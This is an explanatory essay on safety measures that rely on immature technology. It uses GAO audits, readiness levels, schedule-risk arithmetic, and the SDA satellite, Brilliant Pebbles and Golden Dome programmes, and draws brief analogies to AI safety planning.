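# Safety measures that depend on immature technology: delay, cancellation and the lessons for AI

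## How readiness is measured and why schedules slip

A safety layer is one of several measures meant to prevent or limit a given harm. Most safety layers use technology that engineers already know how to build, such as sprinklers or seat belts. Others depend on technology that does not yet work well enough, and they will provide the intended protection only if it improves. Governments have accepted that dependence in missile defence, army vehicle design and transport law. AI developers and research funders have also accepted it, in safety plans that rely on methods or AI systems nobody had built when the plans were published.

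A plan that depends on an unfinished safety layer involves two dates. The readiness date is when the layer will work, and the threat date is when the danger it guards against will arrive. The two are largely independent. A hostile state, for example, does not postpone a new missile because the interceptor is late. If readiness comes after the threat, people go unprotected in the meantime or rely on a fallback, the protection they will use if the planned layer is late or dropped. Slippage, the delay of a planned date, is common in engineering and mostly costs money. When a safety layer slips, the delay can also shorten or eliminate the period in which the layer would have been useful.

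How soon a safety measure will be ready depends largely on how mature its technology is, which engineers measure on a standard scale.

### The nine readiness levels

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) run from 1, when someone has observed a basic principle, to 9, when a system has been proven in use. A technology moves up the scale through demonstrations, each of which must come closer to real conditions than the last. The definitions below condense a table in *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The right-hand column applies them to a hypothetical example, the development of a household smoke alarm.

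| Level | Definition | A smoke alarm at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principle observed | Physicists notice that smoke drifting through a beam scatters the light |
| 2 | Concept or application formulated | Someone proposes a ceiling device that sounds a horn when light scatters |
| 3 | Proof of concept by analysis and experiment | Bench tests show that the signal rises early enough in a fire to be useful |
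| 4 | Components validated in a laboratory | Sensor, circuit and horn, wired together on a bench, respond to a smouldering rag |
| 5 | Components validated in a relevant environment | The same parts respond in a chamber full of dust, damp and heat |
| 6 | Prototype demonstrated in a relevant environment | A complete alarm goes off in a test room where researchers set fire to a sofa |
| 7 | Prototype demonstrated in an operational environment | Prototypes hang for months on the ceilings of occupied houses |
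| 8 | Final system completed and qualified by test | The production model passes its certification tests |
| 9 | Final system proven in real operations | Alarms on sale to the public have woken people in real fires |

A visitor to the laboratory would probably say at level 4 that the alarm works. But it is first exposed to burnt toast and shower steam in the step from level 6 to level 7, and if residents disconnect it after the third false alert, it no longer protects them, even if it did well in the sofa test. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) therefore counts a technology as mature only if it has reached level 7 by the time product development starts. GAO accepts level 6 for satellites because realistic tests in space are hard to arrange.

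Programmes rate only their critical technologies, meaning new or newly applied technologies without which the system cannot meet its requirement. In the first smoke alarms, the sensing chamber would have qualified, but not the plastic case. Newly applied technologies are included because a part with years of reliable service in one role may be unproven in another. Where a programme has several critical technologies, GAO's survey charts it by the one with the lowest rating.

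Managers can build these ratings into a plan through gates and off-ramps. A gate is a decision point that a project may pass only if it presents specified evidence. A common example is the critical design review, where a programme has to show that its design is stable enough for fabrication to begin. An off-ramp is a planned way to take an immature component out so that the rest can go ahead. GAO found that leading companies use off-ramps to get a first usable product out quickly and add the missing feature in a later version. In its satellite audit, though, GAO said that the deferred part must be one that users can do without. Safety layers are hard to defer on those terms, because removing an immature component that provides protection keeps the system on schedule but leaves a gap in its protection.

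Concurrency means starting production or deployment before development and testing have finished. It saves time if the tests go well, but if they go badly, the builder has to repair or replace hardware it has already built, and has often bought the parts for the next batch too.

A fallback needs its own funding and schedule. In April 2026 the US Space Force announced that it would cancel OCX, a new ground control system for GPS satellites that was by then about ten years late. It had a fallback because the military had begun paying for upgrades to the older ground system in 2016, when OCX fell behind schedule. According to The Vanguard USA's *SDA Tranche 1 launch targets Oct. 10 as GPS moves off OCX*, which draws on Air & Space Forces Magazine, the upgraded system must be available by early 2027 to support a satellite launch in 2028, but the parties were still negotiating its formal schedule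 in October.

### What the audits found

Much of the evidence on immature technology comes from GAO's annual reviews of American weapon programmes. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) covered 52 of them, with a combined planned investment of more than $850 billion. Research and development costs had grown by an average of 34.9% over the first full estimate in programmes that began with immature technology, compared with 4.8% in those that began with mature technology. This correlation leaves open whether immaturity itself causes the overruns. The auditors gave no comparable average for delays, but they remarked that many of the technologies were so new that nobody could be certain how long they would take to make operational.

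Twenty years later the pattern persisted in the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast track set up by Congress and the Pentagon. A programme on this track should produce a working prototype, or complete the fielding of a product, within five years of its start. In its July 2026 report GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered the track between 2018 and 2025 had immature technologies at the start, some of them at level 3 or 4. The true share may be higher, because eleven programmes since 2018 started without naming any critical technologies, which left any immature ones they had unrecorded. The Army's XM30 infantry fighting vehicle did not name its critical technologies until seven years after it joined the track, and the Army then rated several of them as immature.

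The fast track did little to mature these technologies. Of eight programmes still on it that GAO examined, seven had technologies that would need further development before fielding. Nine programmes that had entered with several immature technologies made limited progress in maturing them. Two hypersonic weapon programmes, Conventional Prompt Strike and the Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile, delayed their move to the next stage by at least a year. The programme to replace the B-52 bomber's engines also began on the fast track but has since left it. It expects to need seven more years to provide an initial capability, 14 years after the programme started.

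GAO's counter-example is the F-15EX fighter, which started with every critical technology at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. The contrast is real, but it overstates the case for the rule. The F-15EX is a new version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972, and a programme with such a modest aim would have had a good chance on almost any track. The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that a five-year deadline is realistic for assembling technologies that already work, and much less so for inventing new ones.

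Pentagon policy had made this confusion possible. It reserves the fast track for capabilities mature enough to meet the five-year limit and excludes programmes that mainly develop technology, but it also allows programmes to use the track to mature technology faster. GAO recommended requiring programmes that combine several technologies either to start with only mature ones or to develop the immature ones separately. The Defense Department agreed, and GAO lists the recommendation as open until it confirms that the department has acted.

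### The arithmetic of a late plan

Suppose a safety layer needs five critical technologies, and each has a 90% chance of being ready on the planned date. If the five are independent, the chance that all are ready is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If each has an 80% chance, the combined chance falls to 33%, so a director who receives five accurate and fairly optimistic progress reports may be running a plan with a two in three chance of missing its date. For a 90% chance that all five are ready, each would need a chance of about 98%.

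Treating the delays as independent is a simplification. If all five technologies use the same supplier, their delays will tend to coincide. This raises the chance that everything is on time towards that of a single technology, but it also means that one bad batch of parts can delay all five.

Estimates for single tasks are a second source of optimism. When asked how long a task will take, most people give its most likely duration, but a development task can usually finish much later than that and only a little earlier. For example, a task might take 10 months at best, 12 most probably and 24 at worst. A simple model is a triangular distribution, in which the probability rises in a straight line from the best case to the most likely one and falls in a straight line to the worst. The average duration is then (10 + 12 + 24) / 3, or 15.3 months, and the chance of finishing within the most likely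 duration of 12 months is (12 − 10) / (24 − 10), or one in seven.

If five such tasks run one after another, a plan that adds up their most likely durations comes to 60 months, but the average outcome is nearly 77. Finishing within 60 would require early finishes to offset all the late ones, which almost never happens because tasks can run late by much more than they can finish early.

A simulated schedule replaces the single estimate with the whole range. The planner enters the best, most likely and worst durations of every task, together with the order in which tasks depend on each other. A computer draws a random duration for each task, works out the finish date, and repeats this thousands of times. If 80% of the runs finish by a certain month, that month is the date with 80% confidence. For the tasks just described, the results are simple enough to calculate directly:

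| Arrangement of tasks | Plan from most likely durations | Chance of meeting the plan | Date with 50% confidence | Date with 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 12 months | 14% | 15 months | 18 months |
| Five in sequence | 60 months | under 1% | 76 months | 82 months |
| Five in parallel, all needed | 12 months | about 1 in 17,000 | 19 months | 21 months |

The last row combines both effects. Working in parallel saves time, but the system has to wait for the slowest of the five. GAO states in its satellite audit that, as a general rule, the more parallel paths a schedule has, the greater the risk to it.

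A safety layer's schedule is best judged against the date the threat is expected. Suppose the danger is due in month 70 and the five tasks run in sequence. The simple plan has the protection ready in month 60, ten months early. In the simulation, it is ready by month 70 in about one run in six, although both use the same estimates of the most likely durations.

A simulated date is still only as reliable as the estimated ranges used to produce it. If a common cause makes all five tasks in the sequence run late together, the date with 80% confidence moves from month 82 to month 91. The worst-case estimates are a more serious problem. For a technology at level 3, a maximum of 24 months is a guess, and some technologies never mature, so a realistic distribution would include some runs with no finish date.

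Managers can also leave the official date unchanged after the work behind it has slipped. In 2026 GAO found that two major programmes had officially moved their first operational date by more than a year, while eight others had postponed the tests, reviews or production decisions leading up to that date. This preserves the announced date for a while but removes time engineers could use to fix problems found in testing. GAO expects further delays, and the average time from programme start to first capability already exceeds 12 years.

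### How ratings become inflated: the missile-tracking satellites

All of this assumes that the readiness ratings are right. In one well-documented case, at the Space Development Agency (SDA), part of the US Space Force, they were too high. SDA is building a constellation of at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit, some to detect and track missiles and others to relay the data. The safety measure here is missile warning. Russia and China have demonstrated hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre in flight at more than five times the speed of sound, and the existing warning satellites, in much higher orbits, may be unable to track them. Those older satellites remain in service as a fallback, though a weaker one against hypersonic missiles than against ordinary ballistic missiles.

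SDA buys its satellites in batches called tranches, with new contracts every two years. Tranche 0 was a demonstration and Tranche 1 is the first for operational use. The agency hoped to keep this pace by using commercial products with a record in space, and it rated its technology as mature on that basis. In documents from August 2024, it stated that tracking satellites had reached level 6, the pass mark for satellites, before Tranche 1 began and level 7 before Tranche 2. GAO found the statement inaccurate. One manufacturer, L3Harris, was still demonstrating its Tranche 0 design in orbit, and three others had not demonstrated a tracking satellite in low orbit before work on the two tranches started. A separate self-assessment from July 2024 put Tranche 1 at level 7 and Tranche 2 at level 8, although Tranche 2 was less advanced in design and development.

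Part of the error arose because the satellite bodies and their flight software were commercial products designed for requirements different from SDA's, so contractors had to do substantial unplanned work. One contractor's flight software was at level 4 when the programme began, and the company did not raise it to level 6 by the critical design review as it had planned.

SDA listed the whole satellite as a single critical technology, which made such weaknesses hard to see because one number covered the infrared sensor, the laser terminals, the software and everything else. GAO's annual survey rates a programme by its least mature technology. Under that convention, the satellite with the level 4 software would have started at level 4.

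The ratings also came from informal assessments by the contractors. Companies that hope to win the next tranche have a reason to rate themselves generously, though GAO attributes the problem to method and accuses nobody of bad faith. SDA told reporters that it disagreed with the specifics of many of GAO's assertions, according to Breaking Defense's *SDA must be ‘more realistic’ about real risks*, but its statement gave no details. The Defense Department agreed with five of GAO's six recommendations, including a proper readiness assessment for new critical technologies from Tranche 3 onwards, and partly agreed with the sixth.

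The Space Development Agency (SDA) had planned to launch the first Tranche 1 tracking satellites in April 2025. In June 2024 the schedules of both tracking contractors showed that they would miss their launch dates, but a month later SDA told the Government Accountability Office that the launches were on time. Early in 2025 SDA postponed them to the autumn, and it later postponed them again, to May 2026 at the earliest. A key component that several contractors bought from the same company contributed to the delays. After the contractors had passed their critical design reviews in 2023, the component turned out to need redesign and new qualification tests. Two contractors changed suppliers, and one contract needed a further design review nearly a year after the original.

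By 10 October 2026, SDA had 84 Tranche 1 satellites in orbit after four of ten planned launches, according to ExecutiveGov's *SDA Launches Fourth Tranche 1 Plane With Northrop Satellites*. All 84 are data-relay satellites. SDA launched 42 in autumn 2025, 21 in July 2026 (Smith 2026, *SDA's Third Tranche 1 Launch Puts 21 More Data Transport Satellites*) and 21 in October. It had launched none of the tranche's 28 tracking satellites, about 18 months after the original date for the first.

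SDA ordered satellites for later tranches anyway. In December 2025 it signed contracts for 72 Tranche 3 tracking satellites, for about $3.5 billion. In July 2026 it ordered 36 more tracking and missile-defence satellites (Aviation Week, *SDA Taps L3Harris, Sierra Space For Additional Tracking Layer Sats*), for $955 million from L3Harris and $798 million from Sierra Space (Wolfe, 2026, *L3Harris and Sierra Space Receive $1.75B for SDA Tranche 3, Tracking Layer*). According to GAO, SDA estimates that the first operational demonstration of a Tranche 1 tracking satellite will take place in January 2027, 13 months after the first Tranche 3 contracts and less than six months before the first planned Tranche 2 launch.

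This is concurrency on a large scale, and there is a case for it. Each satellite lasts only about five years, so satellites must be replaced constantly to avoid gaps in the constellation, and engineers may be able to correct one tranche's faults in the next. But this works only if they learn of the faults before the next tranche is ordered. A contractor responsible for the infrared sensor told GAO that its Tranche 0 satellites were launched without the software for processing data on board, and that the first of them received it in March 2025, nearly two years after launch. By then the materials for Tranches 1 and 2 had been delivered, and the design could no longer change much. Another contractor said that the two-year schedule pushed it towards "band-aid" repairs. SDA awards its contracts every two years regardless of how the satellites have performed, so the decision to start a new tranche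 is not a gate in the sense defined above.

### What a readiness level leaves out

Better ratings would have helped SDA, but some of its difficulties came from making components work together, on which the scale gives little guidance. Raytheon took a contract in February 2023 for seven tracking satellites and asked to end it later that year. The company had understood the task of detecting and tracking missiles but underestimated what the satellites would have to do as part of a larger network, such as operating alone after losing their connection to the ground. It did not think it could write the extra software in time. SDA and Raytheon reduced the contract to two studies.

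On the ground, General Dynamics had to connect its central control system to separate systems from five satellite contractors. The interfaces did not fit, even though all of them were building to the same top-level specification. General Dynamics had also planned to reuse existing software, but it did not meet the military's cybersecurity rules, and the company's estimate for that work rose from $743,000 to $6.8 million.

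The laser links between satellites are a clearer example of the same gap, because a high readiness rating for each of two terminals is no evidence that they can connect to each other. By July 2025, only two of the four Tranche 0 contractors had shown that satellites from different builders could connect in space, and both had bought their terminals from the same subcontractor.

A single rating for the whole satellite hides the immature software inside it, while separate ratings for the parts don't show whether they work together. GAO prefers separate ratings, arguing that a short list of critical technologies also leads planners to underestimate how much integration lies ahead. That seems right, provided someone also tests the parts together. The definitions for level 6 and above call for a prototype of a system or subsystem, but a subsystem can pass in isolation, and SDA's satellites are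 useful only as a network.

The scale also doesn't measure time. Its levels are ranked, but moving from one to the next can take a month or a decade. Going from 4 to 5 may require a new test chamber, while going from 6 to 7 may require a rocket launch and a two-year wait for a software upload. Ratings also don't account for the opponent. SDA's sensors have to find dimmer and faster targets than the older satellites did, against a background that shifts quickly because the satellites themselves move so fast. A sensor proven against one generation of missiles may have to restart at a lower level for the next. Readiness ratings for AI safety methods would have the same problem, because the systems those methods are meant to control keep changing.

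A planner who wants a readiness date must therefore get the durations from another source, usually the record of similar technologies or the judgement of the people doing the work. Both are available for a mature technology, but the record for an immature one is thin, and the people judging how long it will take often have funding that depends on their answer.

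## Space-based missile interceptors: Brilliant Pebbles and Golden Dome

The US Air Force started its first programme for missile interceptors in orbit in 1961 (Stein, Lewis and Lair, *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, 2026), and no country has deployed one since. The United States has made two large attempts. Brilliant Pebbles began in the late 1980s as a defence against a Soviet nuclear attack and ended in 1993. Golden Dome, a national missile defence that President Trump ordered in January 2025, revived the idea, and by December 2026 companies were building prototypes for it. Engineers on both programmes faced the same geometric problem.

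### Boost-phase interception

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) fires its engines only during the first few minutes of flight, called the boost phase. A small carrier vehicle then releases the warheads one by one, along with any decoys. The warheads and decoys coast through space for about 20 minutes and re-enter the atmosphere in the last 30 to 60 seconds, according to GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993).

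A missile is easiest to find and hit during its boost phase, while its engines are burning. The exhaust is hot and bright, the path is predictable, and the missile has not yet released its warheads and decoys, so one collision can destroy as many as ten warheads. Later, the defender must tell the warheads from the decoys. Even well-known critics of the existing American defences have favoured boost-phase interception in some form, according to CSIS (2022), a Washington think tank.

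The difficulty is reaching the missile in time. The Union of Concerned Scientists found in *Golden Dome* that even for North Korea, the easiest case, the point where an interceptor would meet the missile is more than 500 km from any likely surface base. For launch sites deep inside Russia or China, the only practical approach is from above.

A solid-fuel missile might burn for three minutes, the short end of the range in SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). In *The "Golden Dome"*, a 2026 talk for the American Physical Society, physicists estimated that a defence probably could not fire, even automatically, until 45 seconds after ignition, because sensors must first see the plume and plot a rough course. It would usually need another 30 seconds or more to confirm that the rocket was an ICBM on an attacking course. A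 30-second wait would leave the interceptor 105 seconds to leave its orbit, accelerate and steer into the missile before the engines stop. The interceptor needs no explosive, because the speed of the collision does the damage.

An interceptor cannot stay above a launch site and also be close enough to reach a missile in time. A satellite stays above one spot only at an altitude of about 36,000 km, which is hours away from the missile. At 400 km, the altitude in the Brilliant Pebbles design, an interceptor moves at about 8 km per second and circles the Earth in roughly an hour and a half. It is near a given launch site for a couple of minutes, and by the time it comes round again, the Earth has turned and the site lies well to one side of its path.

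The number that must orbit for one to be in reach depends on how much ground each can cover. If an interceptor averages 4 km per second (an assumption for the sake of the example), it flies 420 km in 105 seconds. It can therefore reach missiles inside a circle of that radius, an area of about 554,000 square km. The Earth's surface is about 920 times as large, so if the interceptors are evenly spread, 920 must be in orbit for an average of one to be within reach. The same calculation for other timings gives:

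| Boost phase | Time to detect and decide | Flying time left | Reach | Interceptors in orbit for each one in reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 75 seconds | 225 seconds | 900 km | 200 |
| 3 minutes | 75 seconds | 105 seconds | 420 km | 920 |
| 3 minutes | 105 seconds | 75 seconds | 300 km | 1,800 |

The area each interceptor can cover grows with the square of its flying time, so taking another half-minute to decide whether to fire roughly doubles the number of interceptors needed. These figures are also optimistic, because they ignore the time an interceptor spends accelerating and descending to the missile's altitude, and because they are averages, so at some moments no interceptor would be within reach. The physicists' fuller calculation allowed 30 seconds to assess the launch and a single interceptor for each missile. On those assumptions, defending the continental United States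 would take 4,000 interceptors against one solid-fuel ICBM and 40,000 against ten launched together.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, assumed a lower number in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), with 7,800 satellites to counter ten nearly simultaneous launches, or 780 per missile. The fivefold difference presumably comes from different assumptions about the missiles, the interceptors and the time allowed for a decision. In both calculations, more than 99.8% of the constellation would be out of position for any one missile.

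### The cost-exchange test

*The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles* (Baucom, 2004) quotes a 1960 study in which Pentagon scientists warned that a space-based defence would need many thousands of interceptors, of which only a small fraction could attack at any instant. They thought its economics would depend on reliability and the enemy's response.

Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to President Reagan, turned that worry into a rule in a 1985 speech, and the administration adopted the rule as a condition for deploying any missile defence. The defence had to be survivable, so that an enemy could not destroy it first. It also had to be "cost effective at the margin", meaning that extending the defence had to cost less than extending the attack.

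The rule compares *a*, what the attacker pays to add one more missile, with *d*, what the defender pays to be able to stop it. If *d* is smaller than *a*, an attacker who tries to overwhelm the defence by building more missiles will spend more than the defender does to keep up. If *d* is larger, the attacker can outbuild the defence while spending less than the defender. The comparison excludes money already spent on the first version of the system.

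Orbital geometry makes *d* large. An attacker can launch all its missiles at once from the same region, when most of the interceptors are elsewhere, so the defender needs another few hundred or few thousand satellites for each extra missile in the salvo. CBO put the price of a satellite at $22 million. At 780 satellites per missile, *d* is about $17 billion before any replacements, and any country that can build ICBMs can add one for far less.

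The result depends almost entirely on the price of an interceptor. In 1988 the designer of Brilliant Pebbles expected to mass-produce them for as little as $100,000 each. At that price, 780 interceptors would cost $78 million, roughly the cost of a large ICBM, and the defence could reasonably have been said to pass. Inflation since 1988 explains less than a factor of three of the 220-fold difference between the two prices.

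### Brilliant Pebbles

Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, soon nicknamed Star Wars, in 1983. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) ran it from 1984. SDIO's first design for an orbital layer grouped about ten interceptors inside each of several hundred large "garage" satellites, so one Soviet anti-satellite weapon could have destroyed a garage and all its interceptors. By April 1988, SDIO's cost estimate for the whole first phase, including ground-based parts, had risen from $40–60 billion to $75–100 billion.

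Lowell Wood, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, proposed putting thousands of small interceptors into orbit separately instead of housing them in "garage" satellites. Each would have its own sensors and computer, and a protective "life jacket" would supply power and communications. Once a human commander had given permission, the interceptors would find the missiles, divide the targets among themselves and steer into them. Wood wanted to build them from parts only slightly more advanced than those in camcorders and office workstations. He considered about 7,000 interceptors reasonable and estimated that even the worst imaginable attack would require 100,000, at a total cost of $10 billion.

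Other people's estimates were higher. In February 1989 the departing head of SDIO, General James Abrahamson, thought the system could be working in five years for less than $25 billion. By May of that year, estimates of the price per interceptor ran from $250,000 to $1 million. Ambassador Henry Cooper, who took over SDIO in 1990 and strongly supported the design, later put the cost of 1,000 interceptors at $11 billion in 1991 dollars, including launch, 20 years of operation and one replacement for each. That works out to $11 million for each place in the constellation.

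In 1989 SDIO commissioned several reviews of Brilliant Pebbles. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, found no technological "show-stoppers", but warned that commercial electronics were not hardened against nuclear explosions and that countermeasures were a serious threat. The Defense Science Board also found problems but no fundamental flaw. A joint cost review by SDIO and the Air Force concluded that replacing the garages with Brilliant Pebbles would cut the cost of the first phase from $69 billion to $55 billion. The reviews were favourable, but they assessed a concept and the state of its components, because nobody had yet built a complete interceptor.

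On 25 August 1990, the first flight test launched a package of sensors on a rocket from Wallops Island, Virginia. The package was supposed to separate and then track the rocket's burning third stage. An explosive bolt on the rocket's protective nose cover fired too early, and the cover tore out the telemetry equipment as it detached. Controllers lost their data 81 seconds into the flight. The fault was unrelated to the sensors, but it delayed the test schedule by ten months.

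That delay mattered because SDIO had already arranged for development to overlap with the tests. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1991) called the programme highly concurrent because SDIO would be paying contractors to improve the design before Livermore had fully shown that it worked. GAO calculated that another four months' delay would push the tests past the summer of 1993, when the president was due to decide on full-scale development. SDIO then reduced the overlap significantly, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Brilliant Pebbles Program* (1994). That report also cites a later GAO finding that SDIO had described one of the first two flights as 90% successful without disclosing that it had lowered the goals.

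In January 1991, with the Soviet Union weakening, President George H. W. Bush redirected the programme from defending against a massive Soviet attack to defending against limited strikes from any source. The number of interceptors required fell from about 4,000 to about 1,000. In May, SDIO awarded Martin Marietta and TRW competing development contracts worth a combined $658 million.

Senator Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee, asked GAO how SDIO knew that the new version would be effective. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1992) reported that SDIO relied on computer simulations of more than 40 attacks. These assumed that every interceptor would detect, track and hit its target as specified. They also assumed how long ground control would take to authorise an interception, a delay that is critical because of the geometry. SDIO's own reviewers had examined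 ten such simulations and found none completely acceptable as a general-purpose tool. SDIO had suspended formal checks in 1991, partly for lack of money and partly because the design kept changing. Cooper replied that simulation was normal at this stage. GAO agreed that no other method was available, but warned Congress that the results did not show that anyone could build the system.

By then Congress had passed the Missile Defense Act of 1991, a compromise that called for "robust funding" of research on Brilliant Pebbles but excluded it from the first defence to be deployed. SDIO kept it a high priority. At a hearing in April 1992, Nunn told Cooper that SDIO was planning to spend $2.6 billion on something that could not contribute to the deployment Congress wanted by 1996. Cooper cut $2 billion from planned spending on space-based interceptors, which delayed Brilliant Pebbles by 30 months.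 In October a third flight failed when the booster broke up and safety officers destroyed it 55 seconds after launch.

In January 1993 the Pentagon converted Brilliant Pebbles from an acquisition programme, meant to produce a weapon, into a technology research programme. The revised contracts dropped three of the four planned hardware and concept tests, replaced formal design reviews with a progress review every six months, and moved their end date to January 2000. The new Clinton administration reduced the programme further, and on 1 December 1993 officials ordered all work to stop.

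### Why Brilliant Pebbles ended

The technical failures that Baucom describes were rocket failures, and no reviewer identified a flaw that would have made the interceptor impossible. But there was also little evidence that it would work. After four years and nearly $1.1 billion, nobody had tried to hit a target with one in flight, and the contractors' own flight tests were still a year or two away. JASON's concerns about countermeasures were also unresolved.

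The funding problems began before Brilliant Pebbles. SDIO planned as if only technical progress would limit its schedule, but Congress gave it an average of 29% less than it requested between 1985 and 1993, according to GAO's second review titled *Ballistic Missile Defense*, from July 1993. GAO blamed the executive branch for starting projects on unrealistic funding assumptions. Extending the projects raised their cost. The combined value of the two development contracts rose from $658 million to $1.2 billion as their end date moved from 1995 to 2000, although some of the increase paid for changes in the work.

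The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 prohibited space-based defences, and many Democrats in Congress wanted to preserve the treaty. The end of the Soviet Union removed the threat the programme was meant to counter, and the Clinton administration gave priority to defending troops abroad against shorter-range missiles. The inspector general attributed the stop-work order mainly to Congress, which had cut the 1994 request from $640 million to $35 million. But according to Baucom, the Pentagon had already lowered its own 1994 figure to $75 million that March, so the administration shares the responsibility.

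Supporters have long argued that the design was sound and was cancelled for political reasons. Cooper wrote in 2001 that with full funding and without the treaty, the first interceptors could have been operating by 1996. The best evidence for this view is Clementine, a space probe that flew in 1994 with cameras and sensors developed for Brilliant Pebbles. It photographed the Moon for more than two months and completed a full orbit without ground control. All 23 of its lightweight technologies worked, though a computer fault later used up the probe's fuel and prevented a planned asteroid flyby.

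Clementine demonstrated the components in space, which is considerable progress on the readiness scale. But it did not have to find an accelerating missile within seconds or collide with anything, and it was one spacecraft rather than a thousand working together. The supporters are probably right about why the programme ended when it did. Their case for the 1996 date is much weaker, because they assume that five or six years of unfinished testing would have gone well.

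The cancellation left the United States little more exposed to a massive Soviet attack, the original danger, because that threat had receded before the defence was ready. The government continued to plan ground-based interceptors against limited strikes.

### Golden Dome's conditional interceptors

American interest in orbital interceptors revived with Trump's executive order of 27 January 2025, which required plans for large numbers of them, capable of boost-phase interception. In April 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, told a House subcommittee that the technology to meet the threat existed, but that nobody yet knew whether it would work at scale and at an affordable price. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* (2026) quotes him as saying that if it would not, "we will not produce it because we have other options".

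Later that month the Space Force announced that 12 companies had won prototype agreements worth up to $3.2 billion in total. The companies include Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, SpaceX and startups such as True Anomaly. The agreements are part of a prize competition that pays companies for reaching milestones. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that under the plan officials gave industry that year, each early winner would have received only $120,000 and paid most of the cost of a ground demonstration itself.

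The competition has four gates, which Guetlein described in August 2026 in Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026):

1. The company completes a design and tests its components.
2. It builds hardware capable of going into space.
3. It proves that the hardware works there.
4. It proves that the hardware works as part of the wider Golden Dome network.

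Only after the fourth gate will the Pentagon decide whether the interceptors are affordable and scalable, and so whether to order production.

The first gate closed in August. Before seeing the results, Guetlein told reporters that every company looked likely to continue. But on 30 November Bloomberg reported that officials had removed five companies from parts of the contest because of poor results at this gate, according to Reuters' *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*. Officials cut SpaceX, Turion Space and General Dynamics Mission Systems from the work on satellite control software, and Booz Allen Hamilton and Firefly Aerospace from the work on firing an interceptor from a spacecraft. SpaceX remains in the hardware competition.

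The Space Force plans flight demonstrations of the orbital interceptors in 2027, according to *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* (Jamison, 2026). By 2028 it wants to be able to demonstrate in orbit that the interceptors work with the rest of the network. Golden Dome as a whole is due to have an initial capability in the summer of 2028 and to be complete in 2035. If the Pentagon keeps to its production rule, the 2028 capability will have to come almost entirely from other layers, because the interceptor prototypes will only just have reached the fourth gate.

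### The two cost estimates

Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion. CBO's estimate in May 2026 was $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The administration had published no detailed plan, so CBO priced a notional system with roughly the capabilities in the executive order.

The interceptors account for most of CBO's total. CBO estimated that they would cost $720 billion to develop, deploy and maintain, and another $1 billion a year to operate. A first set of 7,800 satellites at $22 million each would cost $172 billion, nearly all of Guetlein's figure. Air resistance at their altitude would bring the satellites down within about five years, so the Pentagon would have to buy nearly 1,600 replacements every year. Over 20 years it would buy about 31,000 satellites, the equivalent of four complete constellations.

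Without the interceptors, CBO's total would be about $450 billion, still more than twice $185 billion. The rest of the difference must come from the size of the other layers, the number of years counted and the prices assumed. In NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026), Guetlein objects to the prices, saying that outside groups "just take the cost of a legacy system and they multiply it out". Tom Karako, a missile defence expert at CSIS, pointed out in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that CBO had to assume the number and type of interceptors. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports that Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute has projected costs from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, depending mainly on the interceptors.

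Guetlein's figure is hard to reconcile with a constellation on the scale CBO assumed, even if he is right that mass production will make satellites cheaper than older military systems. At a quarter of CBO's price per satellite, four constellations would still cost about $172 billion. The two estimates are easier to reconcile if Golden Dome ends up with few or no orbital interceptors.

CBO's more expensive system could fully engage an attack by a regional adversary such as North Korea, but CBO acknowledges that a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack would overwhelm it (Federal News Network, *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years*, 2026).

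### The dispute over 2027 funding

Most of Golden Dome's funding so far has come from the nearly $25 billion that Congress approved in 2025 through reconciliation, a procedure that allows a budget bill to pass the Senate by a simple majority. For 2027 the Pentagon requested another $17.1 billion by the same route and only $398 million in ordinary appropriations. In November 2026 senators responsible for defence appropriations objected that relying on one-off funding threatened the programme, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). Their bill would add $9.4 billion in ordinary funding, bringing the total to a little over half the request, and would require an independent cost estimate within 90 days.

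Guetlein had warned in August that the programme was in jeopardy if Congress could not agree on how to pay for it, but Marcia Holmes, the deputy director, said in November that the existing money was under contract and work was continuing. These statements are compatible because the earlier payment covers current work, while the dispute is about funding for later work. A second reconciliation bill looks unlikely because Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, have questioned the programme's cost and necessity (The Insider, 2026).

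The 2027 request also includes less money for interceptors than it appears to. Budget documents list $1.39 billion for "space-based interceptors", but Aviation Week found that the money would go to a communications network for satellites. That network would be useful to an interceptor constellation, though it would not bring an interceptor closer to the third gate.

### What the gates cover

The gates deal well with the concurrency that GAO criticised in 1991, because Guetlein has promised not to order production until a prototype has worked in orbit. The fourth gate also tests integration, which readiness ratings for separate components leave out. The eliminations in November suggest that officials will enforce the standards, at least against individual companies. Stopping the whole layer would be harder, because it would mean telling a president that a central part of the plan had failed.

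If a prototype interceptor hit a test missile, it would show that the hardware works, but not that a full constellation would provide the intended coverage. Before deployment, engineers could only simulate, much as SDIO did in 1992, whether thousands of interceptors would cover a launch site without gaps or reach ten missiles at once.

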